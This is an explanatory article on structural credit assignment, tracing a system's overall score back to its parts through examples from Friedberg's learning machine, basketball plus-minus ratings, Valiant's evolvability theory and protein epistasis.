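# Structural credit assignment when only the whole system is scored

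## What is the structural credit assignment problem?

Structural credit assignment is the problem of tracing the success or failure of a whole system back to its parts. For example, a football manager who has only a season's match results must work out which players helped, which made no difference and which did harm. A plant breeder faces the same problem when trying to tell from the weight of a harvest which genes raised the yield. So does an engineer who has one accuracy figure for a neural network with thousands of units.

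A part, or component, is any piece of a system that could be present, absent or different, such as a gene, an instruction in a computer program, a unit in a network or a member of a team. The system score is the single number, or the verdict of success or failure, that the whole system receives.

### A million decisions and one result

Marvin Minsky gave the classic statement of the problem in his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that a chess program has a definite criterion of success, since it wins or loses the game, but that each win involves a vast number of internal decisions. He asked how to distribute credit for the win among them.

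He suspected that many researchers working on "self-organizing" systems and random neural nets did not feel the urgency of this problem. He asked whether, if winning a game involved one million decisions, a learning machine could simply give each decision one millionth of the credit.

Rewarding every decision equally after a win could work in certain special cases. Minsky cited a few machines that learned this way, and he attributed their success to the connections they reinforced (that is, made more likely to operate again) being independent enough of one another. If a decision does some good whatever the other decisions are, it will turn up in wins more often than in losses, and its tiny rewards will add up over many games. But Minsky thought such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. Harder problems call for hierarchies of decisions, where one choice matters only because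 of another choice above it. There the machine would have to make very small adjustments after each game to be reasonably sure of settling on a good answer, and he expected the running times to become "fantastic". He and the computer scientist Allen Newell favoured rewarding a program for reaching subgoals along the way.

### Friedberg's learning machine

Minsky could point to a failure, perhaps the first documented. In the summer of 1957, Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, went to IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie to find out whether a computer could learn to program itself. The following January, the Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported that he had used an IBM 704 to simulate a small imaginary computer called Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner".

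In Minsky's account, the experimenter set Herman a very simple task, such as computing the AND of two stored bits (the answer is 1 only if both bits are 1) and putting the result in an assigned place in memory. A generating device then produced a random program of 64 instructions, each in its own fixed location. Herman ran the program, and the machine recorded whether it had succeeded or failed. The learner had only this result to use in grading the individual instructions. Each success made the instructions in that program more likely to appear in later trials. In effect, the machine was searching for a good instruction for each of the 64 locations more or less separately.

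Friedberg's machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than trying a new random program on each trial would have. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that the machine had succeeded on its problems, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about."

Part of the trouble was that altering one instruction usually leaves a program's performance unchanged or changes it drastically, and seldom makes it slightly better. Minsky called this the mesa phenomenon, because a map of performance would consist mostly of flat tablelands. A machine that alters one instruction at a time tests one program after another that fails just as the last one did, while random search at least tries a different part of the map on every trial.

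Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to rescue the scheme in a second paper, *A Learning Machine*. They changed the program generator and the rules of reinforcement, and also tried "priming" the machine with some useful instructions. With these changes, the machine did only a little worse than chance. The researchers also ran versions without the scoring mechanism, found that the versions with it generally did better, and concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine to learn.

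Minsky disagreed. He argued that each improvement could have come merely from making the search take bigger steps, and so making it more random, since a more random search naturally performs closer to chance. He wanted to see at least some results better than chance before anyone credited the learning mechanism. The two sides were relying on different comparisons. Running the machine with and without scoring fairly tests whether scoring helps it, and Minsky's objection does not fully explain the difference that Friedberg and colleagues found. Comparing the machine with blind search tests whether the whole scheme is worthwhile, and the machine still failed that test. Scoring may well have helped the machine while the rest of its design held it back.

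Minsky thought the machine had been giving credit to the wrong things. He wrote that credit for a working program can go only to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines (blocks of code that together carry out one job). Suppose that in a program for AND, one instruction fetches the first bit, another combines it with the second bit and a third stores the answer. None of the three achieves anything without the others. When the fetching instruction appears without the other two, the program fails, and the learner gets no sign that a third of the solution is already in place. When all three appear together, the reward goes equally to them and to the 61 instructions in the other locations, which contributed nothing.

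The clearest success in the 1959 paper fits this diagnosis. In a related study, the same researchers divided problems into pieces and dealt with them in order of difficulty. According to Minsky, this part of the work used no reinforcement at all. Such a division can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If a random program has one chance in a thousand of solving each of two independent tasks, it has one chance in a million of solving both, so finding a program that does takes about a million trials on average. Checking the tasks separately, and keeping the first solution while searching for the second, takes about two thousand.

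Despite this record, Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, list Friedberg's work among the origins of their field, which solves problems by varying a population of candidate solutions and selecting the better ones. In the general procedure they describe, each candidate is scored and selected as a whole, so individual instructions don't need scores.

### Which part, and which moment

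Minsky's chess example combines two questions. The first is which of the game's many moves won it. Each move is also produced by many parts working together, and the second question is which part deserves the credit. Researchers call the question about moments temporal credit assignment and the question about parts structural credit assignment.

When choices are made one after another, their order is a rough guide to how much credit each deserves. Donald Michie (1963), who built a matchbox machine that learned to play noughts and crosses, reasoned that the more recent a choice is, the greater its probable share of responsibility for the outcome. Parts that act together have no guide this simple. All eleven players in a football team are on the pitch at once, so timing can't be used to divide credit for the result among them.

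The two problems are nevertheless related, and Agogino and Tumer showed how to turn the temporal one into the structural one in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* (2004). They begin with a single learner that moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. Its score is the sum of those rewards. Ordinarily one would ask which of its moves earned that score.

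Agogino and Tumer instead place a separate decision-maker, called a node, at every state. Before the journey starts, each node chooses the direction the traveller will take if it reaches that state. The traveller only follows the nodes' choices. This turns one learner's series of decisions into a single joint decision by a team, and the sum of the rewards into a team score.

To find the credit due to one node, they subtract from the team score the score that the team would have had if that node had made a "null" move. By their convention, a null move sends the traveller to a dead end where every later reward is zero. In their small example the traveller starts in state 2, moves right twice and collects two rewards, R3 and then R4. If the node at state 3 makes a null move, the traveller collects R3 and stops. The credit for that node is therefore

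(R3 + R4) − R3 = R4,

which is everything the traveller earned from that state onwards. Monte Carlo estimation, a standard method for assigning credit over time, gives the same figure for the same move, since it credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. Often the later moves are still unknown when the node has to learn. If the node then uses an estimate of the rewards to come, based on past journeys, the subtraction reproduces another standard method, Q-learning.

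The construction goes only from moments to parts, and its simple result depends on the convention about null moves. Agogino and Tumer say other conventions are possible. The result is also less simple when several travellers share the board. With m travellers and n squares there are n × m nodes, one for each pairing of traveller and square, and stopping one traveller no longer reduces all later rewards to zero, because the others go on collecting. How much the total falls depends on the system. Still, the construction shows that a question about moments can be restated as a question about parts, so the general difficulties with parts can also arise in sequences.

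### Marginal contributions and interaction

A system with two parts is enough to introduce the vocabulary. One example is a furniture workshop that employs a carpenter and a painter. On a day when neither comes in, the workshop still earns 20 pounds from renting out storage space. The carpenter alone can sell bare chairs, and the painter alone can touch up old ones. When both are there, the workshop sells finished chairs at a much higher price.

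| Who is at work | Takings in pounds | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 0 |
| Carpenter only | 60 | 40 |
| Painter only | 30 | 10 |
| Carpenter and painter | 110 | 90 |

The last column uses notation from game theory. S is a set of parts, and v(S) is the system's score when only the parts in S are present, minus its score when none are. The score with no parts is 20 pounds, so v(S) is 20 pounds less than the score in every row.

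The background of a part is the state of all the other parts at the time when someone adds, removes or changes it. Its marginal contribution is the change in the system score when it joins a given background. For a part i joining a set S, this is

v(S with i) − v(S).

The painter's marginal contribution depends on whether the carpenter is already at work. It is 10 − 0 = 10 pounds in an empty workshop and 90 − 40 = 50 pounds with the carpenter there. The carpenter's marginal contribution is 40 − 0 = 40 pounds in an empty workshop and 90 − 10 = 80 pounds with the painter there.

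In an additive system, each part has the same marginal contribution in every background. If the workshop had been additive, the painter would have added 10 pounds on any day and the carpenter 40, so together they would have made 50 pounds instead of 90. Any departure from additivity is an interaction, and here it is the extra 40 pounds they make only when both work. Interactions can also be negative, for example if the two got in each other's way.

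These terms help explain what separated Minsky's special cases from Friedberg's machine. Minsky contrasted decisions in hierarchies with decisions "summed on the same level", and a system that adds up its parts' effects this way is additive. The imaginary program for AND is at the opposite extreme. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the instruction that stores the answer has a marginal contribution of 1 when both of its partners are in place and 0 in every other background. The number of backgrounds also grows quickly, because in a system of n parts, each present or absent, any one part has 2^(n−1) of them. The painter has two, but one instruction among 64 has 2^63, or about nine quintillion.

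### What people want credit for

Someone who asks how much credit a part deserves may be after any of three things, and interaction pulls them apart.

One reason to assign credit is to decide what to change. If the workshop owner is considering letting the painter go, the useful figure is the 50 pounds a day that the present crew would lose without the painter. The owner may also need figures for arrangements that nobody has tried yet, such as replacing the painter with a second carpenter. Similarly, Friedberg's machine had to choose which instructions to favour in the next program, and what an instruction had done in the last program mattered only as a guide to that choice.

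A person may instead want to know what a part caused. The owner can say that yesterday's takings would have been 80 pounds lower without the carpenter and 50 pounds lower without the painter. Those figures add up to 130 pounds, although the two together brought in only 90. Both figures can still be correct as measures of what each person caused, because the same sale can depend on both people.

It becomes a contradiction once there is a payoff to divide. An owner who has promised to share out the 90 pounds cannot pay 80 to one and 50 to the other, because the shares have to add up to 90. Choosing among the many possible divisions involves a judgement about fairness as well as a measurement. One well-known rule, the Shapley value, averages each person's marginal contribution over the different orders in which the crew could have arrived. It gives the carpenter 60 pounds and the painter 30.

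If the workshop were additive, the painter's 10 pounds would be all of the following at once: the loss if the painter left, the painter's effect on yesterday's takings and a natural wage. In the workshop as it is, 30 pounds may be a fair wage for the painter, but an owner who used that figure as the loss if the painter left would be wrong by 20 pounds. Whether a method of assigning credit gives the right answer therefore depends on what the answer will be used for.

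## What can a score for the whole reveal about the parts?

A score for the whole system can show which parts mattered only if the parts vary between runs. Suppose the workshop's only record is that it took 110 pounds on a day when both people were at work. All of the money may have come from the carpenter's work, the painter's work or the storage space. Repeating the same day a hundred times would give a more reliable figure for the takings, but all three explanations would still fit.

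Statisticians treat this as an identification problem. A quantity is identified if enough data would single out one value, rather than leave several that fit equally well.

### How many runs it takes

If a system of n parts, each either on or off, is additive and every run gives an exact score, n + 1 runs are enough to find each part's effect. One run has every part off, and each of the others has a single part on. There are n + 1 unknowns, the starting score and the n effects, and each run supplies one equation.

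If pairs of parts can also interact, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs adds another unknown, so the experimenter needs 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 runs. If groups of any size can interact, there are as many unknowns as combinations of parts, and the experimenter has to run all 2^n combinations.

| Parts | Runs if additive | Runs if only pairs interact | Runs if any group can interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
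| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

At one minute a run, 20 parts would take 21 minutes, three and a half hours or two years.

The experimenter can't tell from the first n + 1 runs whether the system is additive, because an additive model with n + 1 unknowns can always fit those n + 1 scores exactly. In the workshop, only a day with both people at work reveals their interaction.

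*The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) describes a case with three mutations, two in a protein and one in the molecule it binds to. The score is the binding energy, and a lower figure means tighter binding. Without mutations, it is −8.17 kilocalories per mole. Adding up the effects of the three single mutations predicts about −3.3 for the triple mutant, which would be much weaker binding. Including the three pairwise interactions changes the prediction to about −10.1. The measured value is −8.45, so in this case the scores for the other seven combinations were not enough to predict the eighth.

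Few real systems are small enough for a complete set of runs. A typical protein domain, a section of a protein that folds as a unit, has about 150 positions. Even with only two possible amino acids at each position, rather than the actual 20, it would have 2^150 variants, or more than 10^45. Faure, Lehner and colleagues (2024) note in *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis* that researchers usually have measurements for only some of the variants and must estimate the effects by regression, which finds the effects that best fit the available scores.

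Real scores also vary by chance, and when many parts change at once, changes in the other parts add noise to the measurement of any one part. The figures in the table are therefore minimums.

### Parts that always appear together

Even a very large number of runs can't separate the effects of two parts that never vary separately. Suppose that A and B are always either both on or both off, and that the score is 6 points higher when they are on. A may add 6 and B nothing, B may add 6 and A nothing, or A may add 10 and B take away 4. Any pair of effects that adds up to 6 fits the scores equally well. Poelwijk and colleagues likewise point out that when mutations always occur together in the data, the equations for their separate effects have infinitely many solutions.

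If A contributes 10 and B contributes −4, B lowers the score every time, yet runs with B score higher than runs without it because A is present too. (Similarly, a harmful mutation can spread through a population when it lies close to a beneficial one on a chromosome, which geneticists call hitchhiking.) In an additive system without noise, a single run with A on and B off would show that B is harmful.

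More often, parts appear together most of the time but not always. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, A and B are both on 980 times, A is on alone 10 times and B is on alone 10 times. Suppose also that the system is additive, that the score with neither part is already known, and that chance typically moves each score by 10 points. The runs then give the combined effect of A and B to within about 0.3 points. But only the 20 runs with one part on alone show the difference between their effects, and an estimate of that difference will typically be wrong by about 4.5 points. An estimate that gives A too much credit will also give B too little.

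### Adjusted plus-minus in basketball

Basketball analysts face this difficulty when they rate players from team results. The simplest rating, plus-minus, is the points a team scores minus the points it concedes while the player is on the court. It overrates weak players who have strong team-mates. *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win* (Rosenbaum, 2004) describes a corrected version, adjusted plus-minus, in detail.

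The method treats each stretch of play between substitutions as one run, with ten parts (the players on court) switched on. The run's score is the home team's points minus the visitors' points, scaled to 100 possessions (a possession is one team's turn with the ball). A regression then estimates player ratings so that the total for the home players on court minus the total for the visitors fits these scores as closely as possible. The method therefore assumes that the players' effects are additive.

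Rosenbaum rated 420 players using more than 60,000 stretches of play from each of two seasons, which is far more runs than the n + 1 standard calls for. Kevin Garnett ranked first, at 19.3 points per 100 possessions better than an average player. But the top 20 included some surprising names, and six of them had standard errors (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of between 4.3 and 6.3 points. Rosenbaum thought the ratings were too noisy to be much use alone and combined them with an index based on ordinary statistics such as rebounds and steals.

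Coaches can make individual players' effects harder to estimate, because they choose line-ups to win games and keep good combinations together. Barzilai and Ilardi warn in *Adjusted Plus-Minus* that it can be difficult to separate the effects of two players who almost always appear on court together. Henrik and Daniel Sedin are an extreme case in ice hockey. A post about similar ratings on the website Arctic Ice Hockey noted that the model couldn't separate their effects because they almost always played together.

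Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, thought that the problem was partly shared playing time and partly overfitting, in which a model with hundreds of adjustable ratings fits both the players' real effects and the flukes of past games. He tested this by calculating ratings from games up to February 2009 and using them to predict the winning margins in March and April. The typical error was 12.76 points. Predicting that the home team would win every game by 3.61 points, the average home advantage, gave an error of 12.58, so the ratings were less accurate than a prediction that ignored the players.

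Sill then used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for ratings far from zero, and the error fell to 11.54 points. The penalty grows with the sum of the squared ratings, so it also produces a definite answer for players whom the data can't separate. If two such players' ratings must add up to 6, the sum of squares is smallest for (3, 3), at 18, compared with 36 for (6, 0) and 116 for (10, −4). Ridge regression therefore gives the two players equal credit, though nothing in the results favours an equal split. Predictions don't suffer as long as the two keep playing together, but a club that signs one of them because of the 3 may get a player whose true rating is 10 or −4. Sill's test shows that ridge regression improved predictions of team results, which is weaker evidence that each player's rating was right.

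Jacobs (2026), in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, used broadcast video to work out who was on the court in older games, then applied ridge regression. His data for the 1991–92 season cover 249 games, many of them played by that year's champions, the Chicago Bulls. Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen shared more than 90% of their stretches of play. Jordan's rating was +8.86 points per 100 possessions (95% interval +0.42 to +17.30), and Pippen's was +2.60 (−5.83 to +11.02). The estimates favour Jordan, but the intervals are so wide that Pippen could have been the more valuable of the two, or worse than an average player.

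Much of this uncertainty came from using only one season of data. When Jacobs pooled twelve seasons, Jordan's interval narrowed to between +5.80 and +11.91. Yet the pooled ratings also put several of the Bulls' supporting players near the bottom of the league. These players shared nearly all their time on court with Jordan and Pippen, and Jacobs attributes their low ratings mainly to the model's tendency to concentrate credit on those two. He doesn't conclude that the supporting players were among the worst of the era.

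### When a few tests are enough

Someone who already knows a lot about how a system can fail may need very few tests. For example, suppose one dead bulb in a string of 1,024 puts out all the others. An electrician connects half of the string to the power. If those 512 bulbs light up, the dead bulb is in the other half, and if they stay dark, it is among them. Each further test halves the number of bulbs left to check, so ten tests are enough to find the dead one, since 2^10 = 1,024.

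This is about a hundredth of the 1,025 runs needed to measure 1,024 additive effects. The electrician needs so few because there are only 1,024 possible answers, and each test rules out half of the remaining ones.

The method relies on a single fault, though with two dead bulbs the electrician could still find one in ten tests and then search the remaining bulbs for the other. A fault caused by a combination is harder to find. If two changes to a computer program are harmless separately but crash it together, a programmer who tests the changes in halves and happens to separate those two will find that both halves work.

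Locating a fault by testing part of a system also requires that part to run on its own. Half a string of bulbs can light up, but half an engine won't start whether or not it contains the fault, so testing it doesn't help locate the fault. A mechanic can sometimes avoid this problem by replacing half of the suspect parts with spares known to work.

Many systems fall between having a single fault and having interactions among all the parts. Poelwijk and colleagues cite evidence that in proteins a small group of amino acids interacts strongly while most of the others interact only weakly and locally. If so, biologists could use compressive sensing, a technique from signal processing that recovers a few large effects from far fewer measurements than there are possible effects. Faure and colleagues later fitted models with few interactions to data on mutations, and found that the interactions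 tended to be between positions that physically touch. Physical contact is a likely cause of interaction, so the models had probably detected real interactions. Still, taking fewer measurements works only if most interactions are negligible, and a small sample of variants can miss a strong interaction among many parts.

### Parity

A staircase lamp might have three switches, any of which can turn it on or off. The lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up and off otherwise. A rule that depends on whether a number is odd or even is called a parity rule.

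Count a lit lamp as 1 and an unlit one as 0. Moving the first switch up changes the score by +1 if the other two are both down, by −1 if exactly one of them is up (which can happen in two ways), and by +1 if both are up. Its average effect, meaning its marginal contribution averaged equally over all backgrounds, is

(1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.

The same is true of the other two switches. Someone who set the switches at random and kept a tally would find the lamp lit half the time whether the first switch was up or down. Looking at two switches together wouldn't help, because for each of their four settings the lamp is lit in one position of the third switch and unlit in the other. With 20 switches, the lamp would still be lit half the time for every setting of any 19.

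Parity is therefore the worst case for any method that relies on average effects. Flipping any one switch always changes the outcome, however the others are set, yet each switch's average effect is zero. If a learner rewards whatever was present at a success, as Friedberg's machine did, it would have no basis for favoring either position, because each switch is up as often in failures as in successes.

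But parity is easy for someone who can see the result of each setting. Suppose only some of the 20 switches control the lamp. Flipping the switches one at a time while watching the lamp identifies those switches in 20 flips. A record of random settings also works if it shows whether the lamp was lit for each setting. Each entry gives an equation about which switches control the lamp, and about 30 entries are almost always enough to identify them all.

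The averages are zero only because every setting of the other switches counts equally. If the switches were nearly always down, moving one up would usually light the lamp, and its average effect would be clearly positive.

### What evolution can learn from performance alone

In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) asked which mechanisms natural selection could build in a realistic time. In his model, an organism faces n conditions, each either high or low, such as whether a cell is making a particular protein. An ideal function gives the best response to every combination of conditions. The organism's circuit produces its actual responses, and each response scores +1 if it matches the ideal and −1 if it doesn't. The organism's performance is its average score over the combinations it meets.

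In each generation the model tests a limited number of mutated circuits on a limited sample of experiences. It adopts one that performs noticeably better, if there is one, and otherwise keeps the old circuit or adopts one that performs about equally well. Selection has only the overall performance to go on, and no record of which responses were right. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. (The resources may also grow with the accuracy required.)

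Suppose the ideal circuit responds only when three particular conditions are all high, and every combination of conditions is equally likely. A circuit that always responds is wrong in 7/8 of cases. Its errors fall as it depends on more of the right conditions. The last column of the table gives the errors when the ideal circuit instead follows a parity rule, responding only when an odd number of the three conditions are high.

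| Relevant conditions the circuit uses | Errors if all three must be high | Errors if an odd number must be high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| One | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Selection can reward every step under the first rule, but under parity a circuit that uses only two of the three right conditions does no better than chance. The score landscape for parity is therefore flat except for a single peak, as in Minsky's mesa phenomenon.

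Valiant proved that rules of the first kind, called monotone conjunctions, are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. Under the same assumption, he proved that parity rules are not evolvable if the relevant conditions are unknown and may be any subset of the n, because either the population or the number of generations would have to grow exponentially with n. This second result holds for any genetic encoding of the circuit and any set of possible mutations, and it does not depend on an unproven conjecture about which problems are hard for computers.

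Valiant's proof uses an earlier result by Michael Kearns about learners that receive only statistics about the examples. Parity rules are hard for these learners because different rules are uncorrelated when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. With n conditions, the squares of any circuit's correlations with all 2^n parity rules add up to 1. A circuit can therefore have a correlation of 0.01 or more, positive or negative, with at most 10,000 of them. With 100 conditions there are about 10^30 possible rules, and testing a circuit and finding no such correlation eliminates at most 10,000.

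The proof doesn't cover parity rules that involve only a few conditions. An organism that needed to find the right pair among 100 conditions would have only 4,950 pairs to try. Valiant acknowledged that parity rules may look biologically unnatural, and said his theory predicts this, since evolution could not rely on finding them.

Vitaly Feldman then showed how much of this difficulty comes from the score itself. He proved in 2008 that Valiant's model is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries, as Kanade (2011) recounts in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*. A learner of this kind can propose any function, but it receives only an estimate of how well that function correlates with the ideal one. Mutation and selection can therefore learn whatever any learner could learn from such scores, if we ignore differences in resources that stay within a fixed power of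 n. No method can efficiently learn parity over an unknown set of conditions from these scores, even though parity is easy to learn from individual examples.

A linear separator is a simpler rule that adds up weighted inputs and responds if the total passes a threshold. According to Kanade, Feldman also showed that linear separators are not even weakly evolvable if the process must meet a stricter requirement and work for every possible distribution of conditions. Such a process can't be relied on to do even slightly better than chance. A process designed for one known distribution might still evolve linear separators, whereas parity can't be evolved even in the simplest case, when every combination is equally likely.

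## Does a part have a definite contribution when parts interact?

The obstacles so far have been gaps in the evidence, such as too few runs or parts that always appear together. But even a table with an exact score for every combination of parts may not settle how much each part contributes. Geneticists have complete tables of this kind for small sets of mutations, and they still disagree about how to interpret them.

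### Epistasis

In the early 1900s, the English geneticist William Bateson called a gene "epistatic" to another if it masked the other's effect. In Labradors, for example, one gene determines whether a dog's dark pigment is black or brown, and a second determines whether dark pigment gets into the coat. A dog with two non-working copies of the second gene has a yellow coat, whichever version of the first gene it carries. The first gene therefore makes a large difference to the coats of most Labradors but none to the coats of yellow ones.

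The statistician Ronald Fisher gave the idea a broader meaning in 1918. He was studying traits such as height, which vary by degree, and he used the word "epistacy" for any departure from the sum of the genes' separate effects. Biologists who measure epistasis today mostly follow him. For two mutations A and B, Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026), in *Epistasis*, define it as

(score with both − score with B only) − (score with A only − score with neither).

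This is A's marginal contribution when B is present minus its marginal contribution when B is absent. For the carpenter and the painter, it is (110 − 30) − (60 − 20) = 40 pounds.

A positive result like this one is called synergy: the parts achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. Redundancy gives a negative result. Suppose a cell has two copies of a gene and survives if either copy works. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, each copy contributes 1 when the other is missing and 0 when it is present, so the epistasis is −1. A biologist who deleted each copy separately would see no effect either time, and might conclude that the cell needs neither.

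With sign epistasis, even the direction of the effect changes, so a mutation that helps in one background harms in another. *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium* describes tests of 21 amino-acid exchanges in rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. Most of the exchanges were beneficial in some variants of the enzyme and harmful in others. One variant with three exchanges and another with a different, single exchange both did worse than the starting enzyme, but the variant with all four had significantly higher fitness. Some exchanges were exceptions, including two at one position that did harm in every variant, so their effect has a definite direction even if the amount of harm varies.

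Parts can interact without touching. Jaeger and colleagues describe two mutations at distant positions in an influenza protein, L259S and N334H. (Each name gives the original amino acid, its position and its replacement.) L259S alone harms the virus and N334H alone makes no difference, but together they help the virus escape the immune system. L259S makes the protein less stable, so the virus can tolerate it only if the protein already has some extra stability, which N334H provides.

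### One mutation in four backgrounds

As shown earlier with the three mutations that Poelwijk and colleagues analysed, seven scores may not predict the eighth. Having all eight scores raises a different problem.

The protein contains a PDZ domain, a section that binds a short stretch of another protein, called the ligand. Two of the mutations, H372A and G330T, are in the domain, and the third, T-2F, is in the ligand. The table gives the binding energy in kilocalories per mole with and without T-2F. Lower energies mean tighter binding, so a positive effect means T-2F weakens binding.

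| Other mutations present | Energy without T-2F | Energy with T-2F | Effect of T-2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8.17 | −5.96 | +2.21 |
| H372A | −6.13 | −7.67 | −1.54 |
| G330T | −7.58 | −7.70 | −0.12 |
| H372A and G330T | −6.24 | −8.45 | −2.21 |

At room temperature, 2.21 kilocalories per mole corresponds to about a fortyfold change in binding strength, so the same mutation weakens binding about fortyfold in the first row and strengthens it by about as much in the last. The effect in the third row is smaller than its likely error, so it may be zero.

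Better measurements would reduce the errors but would not make the four effects equal, because each is the correct effect of T-2F for a different combination of the other two mutations. A biochemist who wants to know what T-2F does to the natural, unmutated protein needs the first row, while one who has already made the other two mutations needs the last.

Someone who wants a single number has to choose one row or combine several. The reference effect, measured in the unmutated background, is +2.21. The average effect is

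(2.21 − 1.54 − 0.12 − 2.21)/4 = −0.415,

or about −0.41 in the published table. The two numbers disagree even about whether T-2F weakens or strengthens binding.

Poelwijk and colleagues think the average is usually more informative, because it indicates how far an effect would carry over to related proteins. Some other PDZ domains bind ligands that have the amino acid introduced by T-2F, so the researchers regard T-2F as a mutation whose effect on binding depends on the domain. But we can't tell from an average near zero whether a mutation has this kind of effect or none at all, just as we couldn't for the switches of the staircase lamp.

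The average also depends on which other mutations the experimenter included. If the experiment had left out H372A, only the first and third rows would exist, and the average effect of T-2F would be about +1.0. If every protein had carried H372A, the average would be about −1.9.

Even with a fixed list of mutations, someone has to decide how to weight the backgrounds. Equal weights are simple, but some backgrounds may be rare in nature, and natural selection responds to averages weighted by how common the backgrounds are. Poelwijk and colleagues add that most possible combinations of mutations in a whole protein would probably stop it from working at all, so an average over all of them would reveal little about working proteins. They would prefer to average over a representative set of working proteins, but finding such a set is an unsolved problem.

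### Two codings of the same scores

The reference effect and the average effect belong to two ways of writing down the same table. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, illustrate them with two mutations that have no effect separately. The protein scores 1 if it has both mutations and 0 otherwise. Any table with two mutations fits the formula

score = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂,

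where x₁ and x₂ record whether each mutation is present. In the reference coding, x is 0 for absent and 1 for present. In the average coding, it is −1 for absent and +1 for present.

| Coefficient | Reference coding | Average coding |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 0 | 1/4 |
| c₁ | 0 | 1/4 |
| c₂ | 0 | 1/4 |
| c₁₂ | 1 | 1/4 |

Both columns reproduce all four scores exactly. For the double mutant, the reference coding gives 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and the average coding gives 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. With only the first mutation, the average coding gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

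In the first column, the mutations have no separate effects, and the whole effect is an interaction. In the second, each mutation has its own effect, and there is also an interaction. Adding a mutation raises x by 2, from −1 to +1, so a coefficient of 1/4 means an average effect of 1/2. This is correct, because each mutation adds 0 without the other and 1 with it. Both columns predict the same score for every protein, so no experiment could show that one is right and the other wrong.

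The description also changes if the double mutant becomes the reference. Undoing either mutation then lowers the score by 1, and undoing both lowers it by 1 rather than 2. Each mutation now has a large separate effect, where before it had none, although no protein's score has changed.

Dupic and colleagues argue that the choice of coding should depend on the question. The reference coding suits someone studying how an antibody gains mutations one after another from a known starting sequence. The average coding is more relevant to a population whose members mix their genes by mating, because each mutation appears in many backgrounds. They also object to calling the average coding "reference-free", because although its coefficients don't depend on a wild type, they change with which mutations are in the dataset, as the averages for T-2F did.

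### How epistatic are proteins?

Biologists have recently disagreed about whether proteins are mostly additive, partly because of the two codings. In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) used the average coding to reanalyse 20 datasets. The proteins included antibodies, enzymes and fluorescent proteins, and each dataset covered at least 40% of the possible combinations of the chosen mutations. Park and colleagues fitted a model to some of the variants and used it to predict the others.

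A model with only single-mutation effects accounted for a median of 91% of the variance (a measure of the scores' spread around their mean). Adding interactions between pairs raised the median to 96%, with at least 92% in every dataset. Interactions among three mutations added little. When Park and colleagues instead calculated reference effects from the wild type and its close relatives and used them to predict variants with more mutations, the median was below 20%.

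These high figures depended partly on an S-shaped curve that converts the sum of the effects into a predicted score. The curve flattens at both ends. At the lower end, this is because a protein that already binds too weakly to detect can't score any lower. Without the curve, single-mutation effects explained a median of only 59% of the variance. In one antibody dataset, 99.9% of the variants were at the lower limit, and adding the curve raised the variance explained from 1% to 97%.

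Dupic and colleagues, who had produced some of the original data, replied to an early version of the paper. They pointed out that most earlier studies had fitted their reference-coded models by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. If two models include interactions up to the same size, least squares gives identical predictions in either coding, so the earlier analyses and the new one had found the same landscape. Dupic and colleagues also questioned the use of a curve when the score was already a binding energy, which they expected to be additive without one.

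Their most important objection was that a share of the variance doesn't measure everything that matters. They simulated a protein in which single-mutation effects, pairwise interactions and three-way interactions all had the same total size. Including the three-way interactions improved the predictions only slightly, yet they would strongly affect which mutations could accumulate one at a time without the protein losing its function.

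In *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) accepted that the predictions match but denied that the analyses are equivalent, because the coefficients mean different things. In the example with two mutations, both reference effects are 0 by definition, but a least-squares fit without an interaction term assigns each mutation an effect of 1/2 and attributes 67% of the variance to single mutations. These figures describe average effects, so reporting them as reference effects is a mistake.

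They also warned that calculating an interaction among five mutations in the reference coding means adding and subtracting 32 measurements, which accumulates the errors of all of them. In one of their simulations, the true five-way interactions were zero, but the fitted ones were larger than any other terms. They considered it contradictory to claim that complex interactions are widespread and significant yet explain almost none of the variance. They suspected that this claim also resulted from accumulated error.

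The two halves of that claim can both be true, however, as another dataset in Poelwijk and colleagues' paper shows. It covers all 16 combinations of four mutations in a potassium channel, a protein that lets potassium ions through a cell membrane. The four-way interaction in the energy of opening the channel is 19.07, while the largest average effect of a single mutation is 3.52 in size. But in the average coding, a single mutation moves each score up or down by half its average effect, while a four-way interaction moves it by a sixteenth of its size. The largest single-mutation effect therefore moves each score by about 1.8, and the four-way interaction moves it by about 1.2.

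In these data, the four single-mutation effects together account for about 52% of the variance and the four-way interaction for about 19%. Noise can't explain an interaction of 19.07 with a standard error of 0.81. Park and colleagues' warning still applies where the errors are larger, so each reported interaction needs to be compared with its own error.

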